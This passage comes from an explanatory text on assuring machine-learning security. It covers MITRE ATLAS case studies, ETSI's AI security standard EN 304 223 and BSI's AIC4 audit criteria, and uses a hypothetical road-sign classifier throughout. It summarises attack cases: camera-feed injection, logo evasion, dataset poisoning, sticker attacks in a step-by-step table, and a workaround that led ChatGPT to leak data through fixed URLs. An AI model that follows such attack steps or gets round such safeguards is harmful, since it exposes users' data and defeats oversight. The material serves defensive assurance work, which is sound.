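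An ATLAS entry can depend heavily on its submitter, as one exercise shows. The red team (staff who play the attacker) at iProov, which sells face verification, got past the face checks in a mobile app by replacing the live camera feed with face-swapped images. According to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, the company presents the scenario's inclusion in ATLAS as recognition that the risk goes beyond older kinds of spoofing. MITRE lists no references for the entry. The attack may well work as described, but a reviewer cannot check it from the entry, and iProov has a commercial interest in the threat.

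### Evasion: altered logos on phishing pages

Criminals copy well-known websites to steal passwords, and security companies sell detectors that judge a page partly by its appearance. The target in case study AML.CS0032, which MITRE dates to December 2022, was a commercial detector with several image classifiers. One looked for imitations of known brands and another for forms that ask for input. The classifiers' results were combined into a score, which the system used to decide whether to block the page.

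The attackers altered the brand logos by hand in several simple ways. The classifier that looked for imitated brands missed the pages, but the product's other components flagged them, so the attack did not defeat the product as a whole.

The documentation is fairly good. The Norton Research Group reported the case, and the entry cites the paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", which has supplementary material that a reviewer can examine. The attackers are unknown, and their purpose is inferred, since a logo may be badly copied by accident. The researchers found the examples in the detector's logs, where pages that fooled every component would have been harder to spot.

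The case is a reason to include crude handmade changes in the sign classifier's tests for G2, since PGD and similar attacks do not imitate them. It also suggests a weakness in the design of the example car, which relies on one classifier to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. The phishing detector had other components to catch the mistake.

PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, describes a more damaging case that involved how images reached the model as well as the model itself. The attackers used a virtual camera app to feed generated video to a face recognition service, impersonated another person in a Chinese tax system, and issued false invoices. Better accuracy on genuine camera pictures might not have helped, because the service did not check where its pictures came from.

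Accounts of the damage differ. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the ATLAS summary, in which two people fraudulently collected $77 million. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* puts the value of the fake invoices at US$76.2 million. The value of an invoice is not the amount a fraudster earns from it, so it is worth checking the original reports before citing a loss.

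### Poisoning: a flood of ransomware samples

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* describes how McAfee's threat researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had been uploaded to VirusTotal within a short time, and they contained equivalent text strings.

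According to AVID, the samples also had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce many variants of one original file. Some variants did not run, but detectors still classified them as the same ransomware family.

The weak point was the supply of data, because anyone could upload a file and companies that train models on such a platform's files may take in whatever arrives. A basic check that each sample ran would have exposed many of the fakes. The sign classifier's developer faces a similar risk from outside suppliers and could look for a sudden burst of near-identical pictures.

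The evidence for the poisoning itself is thin. The summary establishes that somebody mass-produced variants and that detectors labelled them as ransomware, but it doesn't compare any model before and after training on them, so it doesn't show that a model became worse. The attacker and the motive are unknown. This case can support the claim that attackers are able to push manufactured samples into a shared data source, but not that a particular number of samples does damage. The experiment by Souly and colleagues is better evidence on how many samples are needed, although it concerned language models.

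An author who searches the newer entries for "poisoned" will find little else for G3. The search returns the ClawdBot add-on, a malicious email tool, and doctored templates that change what a language model receives, but none of these attacks touched training data.

### One attack on the road signs

ATLAS is more useful for finding the steps around the model. Suppose an attacker wants cars to miss a particular stop sign. The attack might go as follows:

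| What the attacker does | ATLAS tactic | Does a robustness test of the classifier include this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's papers and learns which public network the classifier started from | Reconnaissance | No |
| Downloads that network and buys the car | Resource Development | No |
| Tricks an employee of a picture supplier into revealing a password | Credential Access | No |
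| Copies part of the training set | Exfiltration | No |
| Trains a substitute model and designs a sticker that fools it | AI Attack Staging | In part, if testers attack through a substitute |
| Shows printed signs to the car and watches the dashboard | AI Model Access | In part, if testers limit the number of queries |
| Puts the sticker on the real sign, so that passing cars give no warning | Impact | Yes, if the test includes such stickers |

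The first four steps take place outside the model, and some have ordinary countermeasures, such as stronger login checks at the supplier. An attacker with the same password might be able to add pictures instead of copying them, which would move the attack from G2 to G3.

No countermeasure can fully block the sixth step, because MITRE's definition of AI Model Access includes access to the physical environment from which the model gets its data. For a road-sign reader, that environment is the public road.

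Attacks on real products can also combine methods aimed at the model with ordinary ones. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes a ten-step exercise in which MITRE's red team fooled a commercial face identification service with a physical attack. The team's ordinary methods included finding valid accounts.

Another exercise bears on the threat model in C2, where the attacker knows the classifier's architecture but not its parameters. Researchers at Skyld extracted image models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some of the models were unencrypted, and the researchers captured others after the app had decrypted them. Anyone who buys the car has physical access to its classifier, and A1 assumes only that the attacker cannot change the software, which does not rule out reading it. A car's computer may be harder to open than a phone app,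 but the developer now needs either evidence of that or a white-box attacker in C2.

### The claims a record supports

A case study can support a claim that a threat is credible:

- Goal: Altering images by hand to get past a commercial image classifier is a credible form of attack.
- Context: ATLAS release 2026.07.
- Solution: Case study AML.CS0032 and the research paper it cites.

The matrix can also help to support a claim about the developer's own work:

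- Goal: The threat analysis considered each of the 16 tactics in ATLAS release 2026.07, or gives a reason for leaving it out.
- Solution: The developer's record of the analysis, with the names of the people who did it.

The developer's record is the evidence for the second goal. ATLAS supplies only the list of tactics, and a team can go through all 16 in an afternoon without considering any of them carefully.

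As with the defences in NIST's taxonomy, listing a mitigation from ATLAS does not show that it works. In one of the newest case studies, for example, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building or changing web addresses because an attacker could use them to smuggle out private data. Researchers at Radware got around this by giving the model a fixed address for each character and having it open them in the order that spelled out the data.

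An author also cannot argue that the classifier is safe because ATLAS contains no attack like the one in the example. None of the 39 case studies numbered 27 to 65 targets a vehicle or a road sign. Only three of them are about deceiving an image classifier (the phishing detector and two face checks), while four are about ClawdBot alone. These counts mostly reflect what security researchers have been working on.

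### What never reaches the record

An attack on a road sign becomes a case study only after several things happen. Somebody has to notice that the car misread the sign, recognise this as an attack, publish an account of it, and get the account into ATLAS. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 10%, 50%, 20% and 50%. The chance that one successful attack reaches the record is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5%

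If each successful attack independently had a 0.5% chance of being recorded, the probability of having no record after 100 successful attacks would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. An empty record would therefore be very weak evidence that no attacks had happened.

The first two steps are especially unlikely for road signs. The makers of the phishing detector had logs, but a driver who misses a warning may not know there should have been one, and the sticker may be gone by the time anyone looks.

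Exercises pass through this filter far more easily, because the researchers know exactly what they did and usually want to publish it. The ratio of 28 exercises to 11 incidents therefore does not show how often researchers attack AI systems compared with criminals. The set of incidents is also biased, because somebody with the means and a reason to publish has to report each one. Security companies reported six of the 11, Microsoft two, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Ukraine's government computer emergency team one each. A carmaker that discovers a weakness in its own sign reader has much less reason to publicise it.

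ATLAS also cannot show how often attacks occur, which matters to anyone setting a pass mark, because it has no count of attacks or of the systems or journeys exposed to them. Estimating the rate requires both.

MITRE has been working on how ATLAS collects and publishes material. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with its member companies. By the end of its latest phase in April 2026, the project had helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It also set up new ways to submit material, helped to produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report on an emerging incident, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

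MITRE can now add cases quickly. It added an attack on OpenClaw (formerly ClawdBot) three days after the date of the event, while the phishing case took nearly three years. Reviewers can compare some entries with other public records. Two of the 11 incidents link to the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of reports, and the Amazon entry has a number in CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities.

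Faster publication helps only with attacks that somebody has noticed and is willing to describe. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to Secure AI, of which five are banks and none is a carmaker.

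## From problem statement to security requirements: ETSI's work on AI

A carmaker that buys the sign classifier may want to write security duties for its supplier into the contract. ETSI's European Standard sets such duties, while attack taxonomies and collections of case studies do not. ETSI took about six years to move from a problem statement to these requirements.

### The industry group's reports

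In October 2019 ETSI set up an industry specification group on securing AI. ETSI's *Liaison statement* (2019) lists the group's three aims: to protect AI systems from attack, to defend against attacks that use AI, and to use AI for defence. Only the first concerns the sign classifier. According to Land Mobile's *AI security group publishes first findings*, the group's chair, Alex Leadbeater, intended the first report to define the challenges comprehensively while colleagues worked on a threat ontology (an organised vocabulary of threats), the data supply chain and testing.

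That first report, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), divides the life of a machine-learning system into eight stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, software build, training, testing, deployment and upgrades. For each stage, the group asked whether machine learning adds new threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability. It found none in model design or software build, and considered training the most critical stage because training sets the system's basic behaviour.

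The group's list of poisoning attacks largely overlaps with NIST's, but the group also pointed out that careless data collection can degrade a dataset even without an attacker.

ETSI cites the research on altered traffic signs in its discussion of evasion and comments that under such an attack the system "simply behaves as it should". ISO/IEC's 2021 overview instead treats adversarial examples as malfunctions. The disagreement affects who has to act. If a misread sign is a malfunction, the developer should repair the classifier, but if the classifier is working as intended on a manipulated input, the carmaker might reasonably add a second source of information, such as a map with speed limits.

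The testing that the group describes can give misleading support for goal G3, which concerns poisoned training images, because testers use a portion of the training data that the developer has set aside. If a supplier adds 300 stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit", to 100,000 pictures, and the developer sets aside a random tenth, about 30 of them will land in the test set. When the backdoored classifier labels those 30 as speed limits, the test counts the answers as correct.

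ETSI expected standardised algorithms for adversarial testing and formal verification to be important for robustness. But it wrote that many attacks were only of academic interest, because nobody had a motive or a reward for carrying them out. That judgement has not held up well, since MITRE ATLAS includes phishing pages with altered logos from two years later.

ETSI published two further reports in 2021. The first, published in March, surveys existing and possible countermeasures to the threats in the problem statement (ETSI, 2021). Like NIST's list of mitigations, it belongs in a justification, not in a solution. The second, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), followed in August. Its scope, which KIOS's *certification and evaluation* reproduces in a table of standards, covers the manipulation of data but excludes theft as a traditional cybersecurity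 problem. The division is sensible, but an assurance case has to address both, because stolen training pictures also help an attacker prepare an evasion attack.

### A committee and new numbers

Each of the industry group's reports opens with a disclaimer that it represents the views of participating members and not necessarily those of ETSI as a whole. ETSI later moved the work to a technical committee, also called Securing Artificial Intelligence, which reissued the reports under its own name and new numbers.

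| Subject | Industry group | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004, December 2020 | TR 104 221, January 2025 |
| Mitigation strategies | GR SAI 005, March 2021 | TR 104 222, July 2024 |
| Data supply chain | GR SAI 002, August 2021 | TR 104 048 |

The new versions are still informative. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) describes itself as a technical survey, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) is also a technical report. Citing both the old and new document numbers for one subject may mean citing much the same text twice.

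### From a British code to a European Standard

The requirements have a different origin. In 2024 the UK government consulted on a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. *Polish presidency AI workshop*, by the committee's chair, Cadzow, lists the technical specification TS 104 223 as based on that consultation. One sentence in the later European Standard still uses the phrase "the voluntary Code" to explain the category of end-users, which is unclear without this history.

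ETSI (2025) published TS 104 223 in April 2025. After an approval procedure that began on 8 September, ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025 and published it as EN 304 223. The provisions on threat modelling, training data and testing are worded identically in both.

The specification lists 21 outside documents as necessary for its application, including MITRE's list of mitigations, NIST's 2023 taxonomy and company frameworks from Google, Cisco and OpenAI. A strict reader could have concluded that a developer had to apply all of them. In the European Standard, ETSI moved the same 21 documents to a list that conformity does not depend on. This makes the requirements clearer, but it also lets a developer conform without consulting an attack taxonomy.

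Approval gives the standard wider reach and makes it more stable. National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish the text as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. In Slovenia, the text was open for public enquiry until 30 November 2025 and became a national standard on 6 January 2026. A carmaker can now cite one document in contracts with suppliers across Europe.

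Approval adds little technical scrutiny that an assurance case could use. ETSI's magazine article *A world first* (2026) says that the procedure gathered feedback through the standards bodies of over 30 countries, and that the British documents behind the standard drew comments from hundreds of organisations in more than 20 countries. It mentions no objections or replies to them. Those provisions did not change in response to the comments, and what look like two swapped cross-references remain. The provision on protecting training data refers readers to the supply-chain clause for details on securing data, and the next provision refers them to the infrastructure clause for open-source components.

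The standard has no legal effect under the EU AI Act. ETSI describes it as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and ETSI (2025) has published a separate report that maps the Act against its work programme, but neither document creates a presumption of conformity. A harmonised ETSI standard normally has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law, and EN 304 223 has no annex. One commercial catalogue lists the stage of ETSI's technical specification as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)". This is not evidence of a citation in the Official Journal, because the label is automatic and the same entry gives the specification's status as "Not Published".

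### Who has duties

The standard names five groups: *Developers*, *System Operators*, *Data Custodians*, *End-users* and *Affected Entities*. In the road-sign example, the company that trains the classifier is the Developer, and the carmaker that installs and maintains it is the System Operator. A supplier of training pictures is a Data Custodian, because it controls the integrity of data that the model needs. The driver is an End-user. A carmaker that trains its own classifier has the duties of both Developer and System Operator.

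Pedestrians should count as Affected Entities, but ETSI defines that group as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. The intended wording was probably "indirectly affected". As written, the definition excludes a pedestrian hit by a car whose driver missed a stop sign.

The picture supplier has few duties, although it is the only party in the example through which an attacker can poison the training set. ETSI's principle on supply chains applies primarily to Data Custodians, among others, but none of its six provisions gives them a duty. Their main duties relevant to poisoning are under another principle, which requires them to protect training data against unauthorised access and to check the data.

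The standard's 72 provisions differ in strength. In ETSI's drafting language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The following count includes every provision that contains at least one "shall".

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Awareness; secure design; threats and risks; human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Development | Assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation; testing | 31 | 22 |
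| Deployment | Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | Updates; monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement. The principles on testing and monitoring, the two that concern what a system does, have only three requirements among their ten provisions.

### The strength of each provision

These are the provisions that bear most directly on evasion and poisoning:

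| Provision | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Design and implement the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage risks | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Include AI-specific attacks in threat modelling and review it regularly | Should |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Cover the risks of new or changed settings in threat modelling | Shall |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs | Shall |
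| 5.2.4-1.1 | Document the sources of training data | Should |
| 5.2.4-2 | Document the origin and use of public training data | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Record the address and date for each source | Should |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test every release as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | Test again before deployment | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again | Should |
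| 5.4.2-1 | Log system and user actions | Shall |
| 5.4.2-2 | Analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of poisoning | Should |

ETSI's provision on threat modelling gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The examples omit evasion, so a developer of a sign classifier could cover all three and never consider that an attacker might put stickers on signs.

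The requirement to document where data came from applies to public data, such as pictures collected from websites. For the sign classifier, the pictures its developer obtains externally come from commercial suppliers, and naming the source of such data is only recommended. Another provision requires an audit trail for datasets, and two more require risk checks on external components and providers, but none explicitly requires tracing the pictures back to whoever took them.

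The monitoring provision requires a carmaker to keep logs but only recommends reading them. It also does not address how hard an attack on the classifier can be to spot in those logs. If the classifier reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit 80", the log entry looks normal unless someone compares it with a map or with other cars' readings at the same place.

Retesting after an update is also a recommendation, although the proofs and attack results described earlier apply only to one exact classifier file. In announcing another specification, TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining, and proposes automated, continuous assessment instead. TS 104 008 covers conformity in general and is not part of EN 304 223.

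### What an assessor can check

*Conformity assessment* means showing that something meets specified requirements. The developer (first party), a customer (second party) or an independent body (third party) can do it. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* requires CEN's own standards to be written so that conformity can be assessed. This rule does not bind ETSI, but it is a fair test of a requirement, because two competent assessors with the same records should reach the same verdict.

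Some provisions in EN 304 223 pass this test easily. Developers have to publish a *cryptographic hash* of each model component they make available to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The carmaker computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two, which takes seconds. (If the carmaker then converts the classifier for the car's chip, the converted file will have a different hash, so it needs a new one.)

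Provision 5.1.2-2 calls for systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but specifies no attacker, size of change or success rate. One assessor might therefore accept a classifier that withstands FGSM at two brightness steps, while another might reject any classifier that a sticker can fool. ETSI notes under another provision that more risk will remain in AI systems even after controls are in place, so "withstand" cannot mean complete resistance.

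The companion guide does not settle the matter. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives example measures for each provision in four scenarios, three of them about language models and one about fraud detection, but it puts the verification of conformity "out of scope". Its measures are also optional, since a developer may meet a provision in other ways. For 5.1.2-2 it suggests that developers:

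- carry out threat modelling for both ordinary and AI-specific attacks;
- choose standard controls against the threats and document them;
- link each control to test cases that verify its effectiveness;
- plan for monitoring, incident response and recovery.

An assessor can check that each of these sensible activities took place, but a developer could complete all four and still have a classifier that fails its test cases. In the fraud-detection scenario, which is the closest to the sign classifier, the guide tells the developer to include controls for poisoning and evasion but doesn't specify how well they have to work.

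The guide leaves room for weak evidence in several other ways. It lets "regularly" mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on risk. A small organisation whose cloud provider has no evidence of conformity may review the provider's documentation and record its findings on a wiki page. The guide lists NIST's taxonomy among its sources for "complete taxonomies" of attacks, although Vassilev and colleagues state that the NIST taxonomy is not exhaustive. The guide's quotation of the provision on training also includes the words "where necessary", which are not in the published standard, so an assessor should work from the standard itself.

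The European Standard refers to a third ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. In January 2026, after the standard had come out, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that TS 104 216 was still in development and that the UK planned to update its code to match the standard. Until TS 104 216 is published, any claim of conformity to EN 304 223 depends on criteria that someone chose, and the assurance case should include those criteria.

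### From a provision to a claim

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires Developers to ensure that what they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". Applied to the sign classifier, it leads to a claim of this form:

- Goal: The developer tested release 4.2 of the sign classifier, as part of a security assessment, before delivering it to the carmaker.
- Context: EN 304 223, version 2.1.1, provision 5.2.5-1.
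- Context: The classifier file with the published hash.
- Solution: The dated test report, with the names of the testers and the hash of the file they tested.

This is a *process claim*, a statement about what people did. G2, that the classifier reads altered signs correctly at the required rate, is a *product claim*, a statement about what the system does. Both can be worth making, but evidence for the first may not help show whether the second is true.

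Suppose one developer runs FGSM on 500 pictures in an afternoon, finds that the classifier misreads 60% of them, and files the report. Another hires a team that spends a month designing printed stickers to attack this particular classifier, and gets the misreading rate down to 4%. Both developers have a true process claim, and both satisfy 5.2.5-1. The second developer's test report also contains evidence for G2, but that evidence comes from the attacks and the 4% rate, and the standard calls for neither.

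The European Standard does not cite TR 104 066, ETSI's report on security testing, even as an optional reference, so a developer who reads only the standard will not learn of it. The companion guide does cite it. Five years on, ETSI's requirements therefore still do not provide the standardised adversarial testing hoped for in the problem statement.

To argue from the process to the product, a developer would need an extra claim, such as "testing of this kind finds most of the weaknesses that a road-sign attacker could exploit". The recommendation to use independent testers offers one way to support that claim. If the developer's own team finds 30 weaknesses, and an outside team working separately finds 20, of which 15 are on both lists, the developer's team caught three quarters of what the outsiders found. If it caught the same share of all weaknesses, the total is about 30 × 20 / 15 =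 40. The two teams together found 35, which leaves about five undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones. But a reviewer can examine the argument behind it, whereas a statement that the developer followed the standard provides no basis for an estimate.

A developer can also conform to the standard with a known, unresolved weakness. If Developers cannot resolve a threat, provision 5.1.3-2 requires them to tell System Operators, who must then tell End-users. A classifier that a 5-by-5-pixel sticker can defeat may therefore meet this provision if the driver's manual explains the problem. System Operators choose their controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", which takes account of cost, and pedestrians put at risk by the classifier have no say in it.

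Process claims are more useful for answering defeaters. A reviewer of G2 might object that the testers attacked a different file from the one in the car, and the developer can answer with the published hash. A reviewer of G3 might ask what happens if a picture supplier is dishonest. Provenance records help with this if the developer treats the recommendation as a requirement. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", so the records mainly help limit the damage.

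If the developer has 100,000 training pictures and one supplier delivered 4,000 of them, good records let the developer remove those 4,000 and retrain the classifier on the other 96%. Without records, someone has to look at every picture. At ten seconds each, that takes about 280 hours, and a person checking labels may not notice a clean-label attack. The records support the claim that the developer can identify and remove every picture from a given supplier. A reviewer can test this claim by naming a supplier at random and asking for a list of its pictures.

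## Audited controls: the BSI criteria for AI cloud services

Customers of a cloud service can rarely inspect the developer's files. They send data over the internet, receive answers, and usually lack the information to judge the provider's safeguards, according to BSI's web page *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*. An independent auditor can examine the safeguards on behalf of all customers and write a report that each of them reads. BSI published the German criteria for such an audit, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, in February 2021.

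AIC4 does not apply to the classifier inside the car, because it is not a cloud service. But suppose the developer also offers the classifier online. Cars upload pictures of signs, the service returns the sign types, and the carmaker uses the answers to update its map of speed limits. Some attacks then become easier to prepare. An attacker who showed printed signs to a car needed about 17 hours for 1,000 queries, but one with an account on the service could send the same number in less than two minutes at ten pictures a second.

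### How AIC4 builds on C5

The BSI's Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5) sets minimum requirements for any cloud service, and AIC4 adds criteria for services that use machine learning. In the BSI's example of how they fit together, criterion OIS-06 in C5 requires the provider to manage risks systematically, and criterion SR-02 in AIC4 requires it to include AI-specific attacks in that work.

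A customer therefore usually needs both the AIC4 and the C5 report. With the AIC4 report alone, the carmaker might learn that the provider has considered poisoned pictures but not whether former employees still have working passwords. The audit firm KPMG says that an AIC4 audit is possible only if the provider has a valid C5 attestation. The BSI in principle also allows AIC4 to be combined with a comparable catalogue other than C5.

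Use of AIC4 is voluntary. Its criteria cover seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The BSI wrote them mainly for deep neural networks and for boosting and random forests, which combine many simple decision rules. It names image classification as a typical application, so the sign service fits well. A service based on federated learning would need adapted criteria, for example for data management.

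The BSI contrasts AIC4 with ALTAI, a list of questions on trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. ALTAI covers more topics, including ethics and the environment, but nobody can formally audit a company against it.

### What the provider must do about attacks

For goals G2 and G3, the important area is security and robustness, whose criteria have the prefix SR.

The provider starts by analysing threats to the sign service. Under SR-02, the list of risks has to include AI-specific attacks, and the BSI counts attacks that extract data from a model among them. A sensible list would also include altered signs and poisoned training pictures. The provider then has to analyse the effects of a lack of robustness and introduce safeguards to make the service more robust.

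*Explainable AI*, an account by Cognigy, a chatbot company that went through the audit, says that the provider must develop suitable tests for detecting malicious attacks, run them regularly, and take preventive measures against targeted attacks. Neither this account nor the BSI's page names a particular attack, a maximum change to the input or a pass mark. The BSI's explanation is that robustness raises many unresolved research questions, and that how far it can be audited is also an open question.

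DM-02 requires the provider to control who can access the training data, and Cognigy adds that the data should come from trusted sources and that the provider should document it. Access control stops an intruder from adding pictures to the training set, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest supplier from delivering poisoned pictures through the normal channel.

Lastly, the provider must tell customers what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are. The customer is then responsible for any remaining risk. For example, if the report says that the provider tested changes of up to two brightness steps but no stickers, the carmaker bears the risk from stickers.

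The carmaker might decide to change a speed limit on its map only after five cars have reported the new value. If each car misreads a clean sign 2% of the time, and independently of the others, the chance that all five are wrong is

0.02⁵ ≈ 3 in a billion

But a sticker affects every car that passes. If it fools the classifier 90% of the time, the chance that five cars in a row report the wrong limit is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So the safeguard works very well against random errors but poorly against the attack whose risk the carmaker has accepted. Asking a person to confirm any large change to the map would help more.

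### What the auditor gives an opinion on

Auditors carry out this work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The BSI has used it for cloud services since the first edition of C5, BSI's *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*. In an *attestation engagement*, the provider describes its service and controls and states that they meet the criteria. The auditor collects evidence and gives an opinion on that statement. (In a *direct engagement*, the auditor measures the controls against the criteria without a prior statement from the provider.)

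The wording of the opinion reflects how much work the auditor did. With *reasonable assurance*, the auditor states positively that the controls met the criteria "in all material respects". With *limited assurance*, the auditor tests less and says only that nothing has come to light to suggest otherwise.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, often several months to a year. Suppose the sign service requires a second engineer to sign the robustness test report before anyone releases a new classifier. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor reads the rule and checks that the release software enforces it. For a Type 2 report on the whole year, the auditor also picks releases from that year and looks for a signature dated before each one. If two releases have none,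 the report should show this as a deviation.

Cognigy describes the same sequence for AIC4. The auditor first examines design and implementation, then returns a few months later to examine effectiveness. Cognigy also says that the company and its auditing partner usually assess the service's readiness beforehand, so that problems can be fixed before the audit instead of appearing in the report as "exceptions". This is reasonable, but it means a clean Type 1 report may describe a service whose problems the provider fixed only shortly before the audit. A Type 2 report is harder to prepare for in this way.

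Even a Type 2 opinion normally rests on a sample. Suppose the provider received 1,000 deliveries of pictures in the year and required someone to check each one before it entered the training set. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds a record of the check for every one. By the formula for random perturbations above, with 25 tries in place of 3,000, this result is still compatible at 95% confidence with up to about 11% of deliveries, or 110 in the year, having gone unchecked. Auditors usually have other evidence, such as the design of the software that records the checks. The result is reassuring for an honest provider with occasional lapses, but an attacker who knows which deliveries tend to escape the check needs only one of them.

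No public authority vouches for the audit opinion. The BSI does not select the auditors, take part in the audits or receive the reports, and it says that a report's usefulness depends partly on the auditor's qualifications and independence. There is also no procedure for certifying that a provider meets the criteria, although KPMG offers help with "AIC4 certification". A customer told that a service is certified should ask for the report.

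The claim that a Type 2 report supports might look like this:

- Goal: Throughout 2025, the provider tested each new version of the sign service against the attacks in its test plan before release.
- Context: AIC4 (2021), the edition of C5 that the auditor used, and the provider's description of the service.
- Assumption: The releases that the auditor sampled are typical of the rest.
- Solution: The auditor's Type 2 report, including every exception.

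This is a process claim, like a claim of conformity to ETSI's standard. It is stronger than a provider's own declaration because an outsider has checked it and because it covers what happened throughout the year.

An annual audit report covers a past period, so a customer may wait months for an opinion on the version now in use. Under ETSI's scheme for continuous auditing, a model update can trigger a new round of automated assessment, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026).

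### A clean report on a fragile classifier

The sign service could pass its audit with a classifier that is easy to fool. Suppose the provider states in its description that its engineers run FGSM with ε = 2 every month, record the result and present it to a risk committee. Each month the classifier reads about 30% of the attacked pictures correctly. The committee notes that customers use the service for maps, accepts the risk, and adds one safeguard, a limit of 200 queries per account per day.

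The auditor finds twelve test logs, twelve sets of committee minutes and a working query limit. All the controls operated as described and the provider has disclosed the 30%, so the auditor may well have no exception to report. Because of the query limit, an attacker who needs 1,000 queries now needs five days or five accounts, but the limit does not hinder an attacker who designs a sticker on a substitute model at home.

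An auditor could accept a query limit as a sufficient safeguard without having overlooked the classifier's weakness, because the audit opinion is about the controls. A stricter auditor might still object that the limit is not enough. The BSI warns that the existence of a report does not show that robustness is adequate for the customer's application. A carmaker that reads only the auditor's opinion before connecting the service to cruise control would miss the 30% figure given elsewhere in the report.

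Now compare a competitor that has no audit but advertises a robust accuracy of 78%, which it measured with PGD in January. The customer learns quite different things from the two documents:

| Customer's question | The January score | The Type 2 report for the year |
|---|---|---|
| How well did the classifier withstand the attack? | 78% for one version under one attack | Only if the provider discloses the result |
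| Did the provider test the version it released in May? | No information | Yes, within the limits of sampling, or an exception |
| Who could change the training pictures? | No information | The access rules, and the auditor's tests of them |
| Did anyone act on a bad result? | No information | The committee's decisions, if they are among the controls |
| Does the classifier withstand stickers? | No information, unless the test included them | Only what the provider says about the limits of its tests |

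The score is closer to G2, but the report is more useful for judging whether the score still applies. A measurement of the classifier in January is weak evidence about the current one if the provider replaced the file in May or an intruder could have altered it.

A provider can combine the two. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit start from a clearly defined robustness claim rather than whichever test is available, and that tools link the claim to the test settings, the system version and the evidence. The sign service could therefore write a different control into its description: "We release a version only if its robust accuracy is at least 70% against PGD with 100 steps, 10 random starts and ε = 2." If the auditor finds that this control operated, the customer knows that, within the limits of the sample, the year's releases reached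 70% in the provider's own test.

The customer still has to decide whether 70% is enough, and whether PGD was the right attack. An auditor who is used to checking signatures may also miss a badly designed test, such as one in which the gradient is zero. According to the same work, certification schemes should define, among other things, auditor competence, disclosure of the auditor's access, minimum evidence and rules for reassessment, but should not prescribe a single test or threshold for everyone.

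### Who has been through the audit

Few examples are known. Cognigy reported in 2021 that its platform for building chatbots and telephone bots was one of the first to complete the audit. It also reported that the audit firm PwC had audited a Deutsche Telekom service based on the same platform. Both examples use the same technology, and neither is an image classifier. Cognigy described strong demand from companies of various sizes, but it had a commercial interest in saying so because it sells an audited product.

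There may be many more reports. Providers do not send them to the BSI, so it has no register of them. KPMG still advertises help with AIC4 audits.

Cognigy raises a practical difficulty that also applies to the sign service. Its customers build their own bots on the platform, so the result depends on them as well as the provider. If the carmaker retrains the online classifier with its own pictures of Portuguese signs, the auditor's findings about the provider's data do not cover those pictures.

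### Tests beside questions: the finance criteria

In 2025 the BSI published its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, which brings technical tests closer to the audit. The catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to a summary of the same title by the consultancy d-fine. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools, and references to laws and standards. The BSI developed the criteria from real uses of AI in finance.

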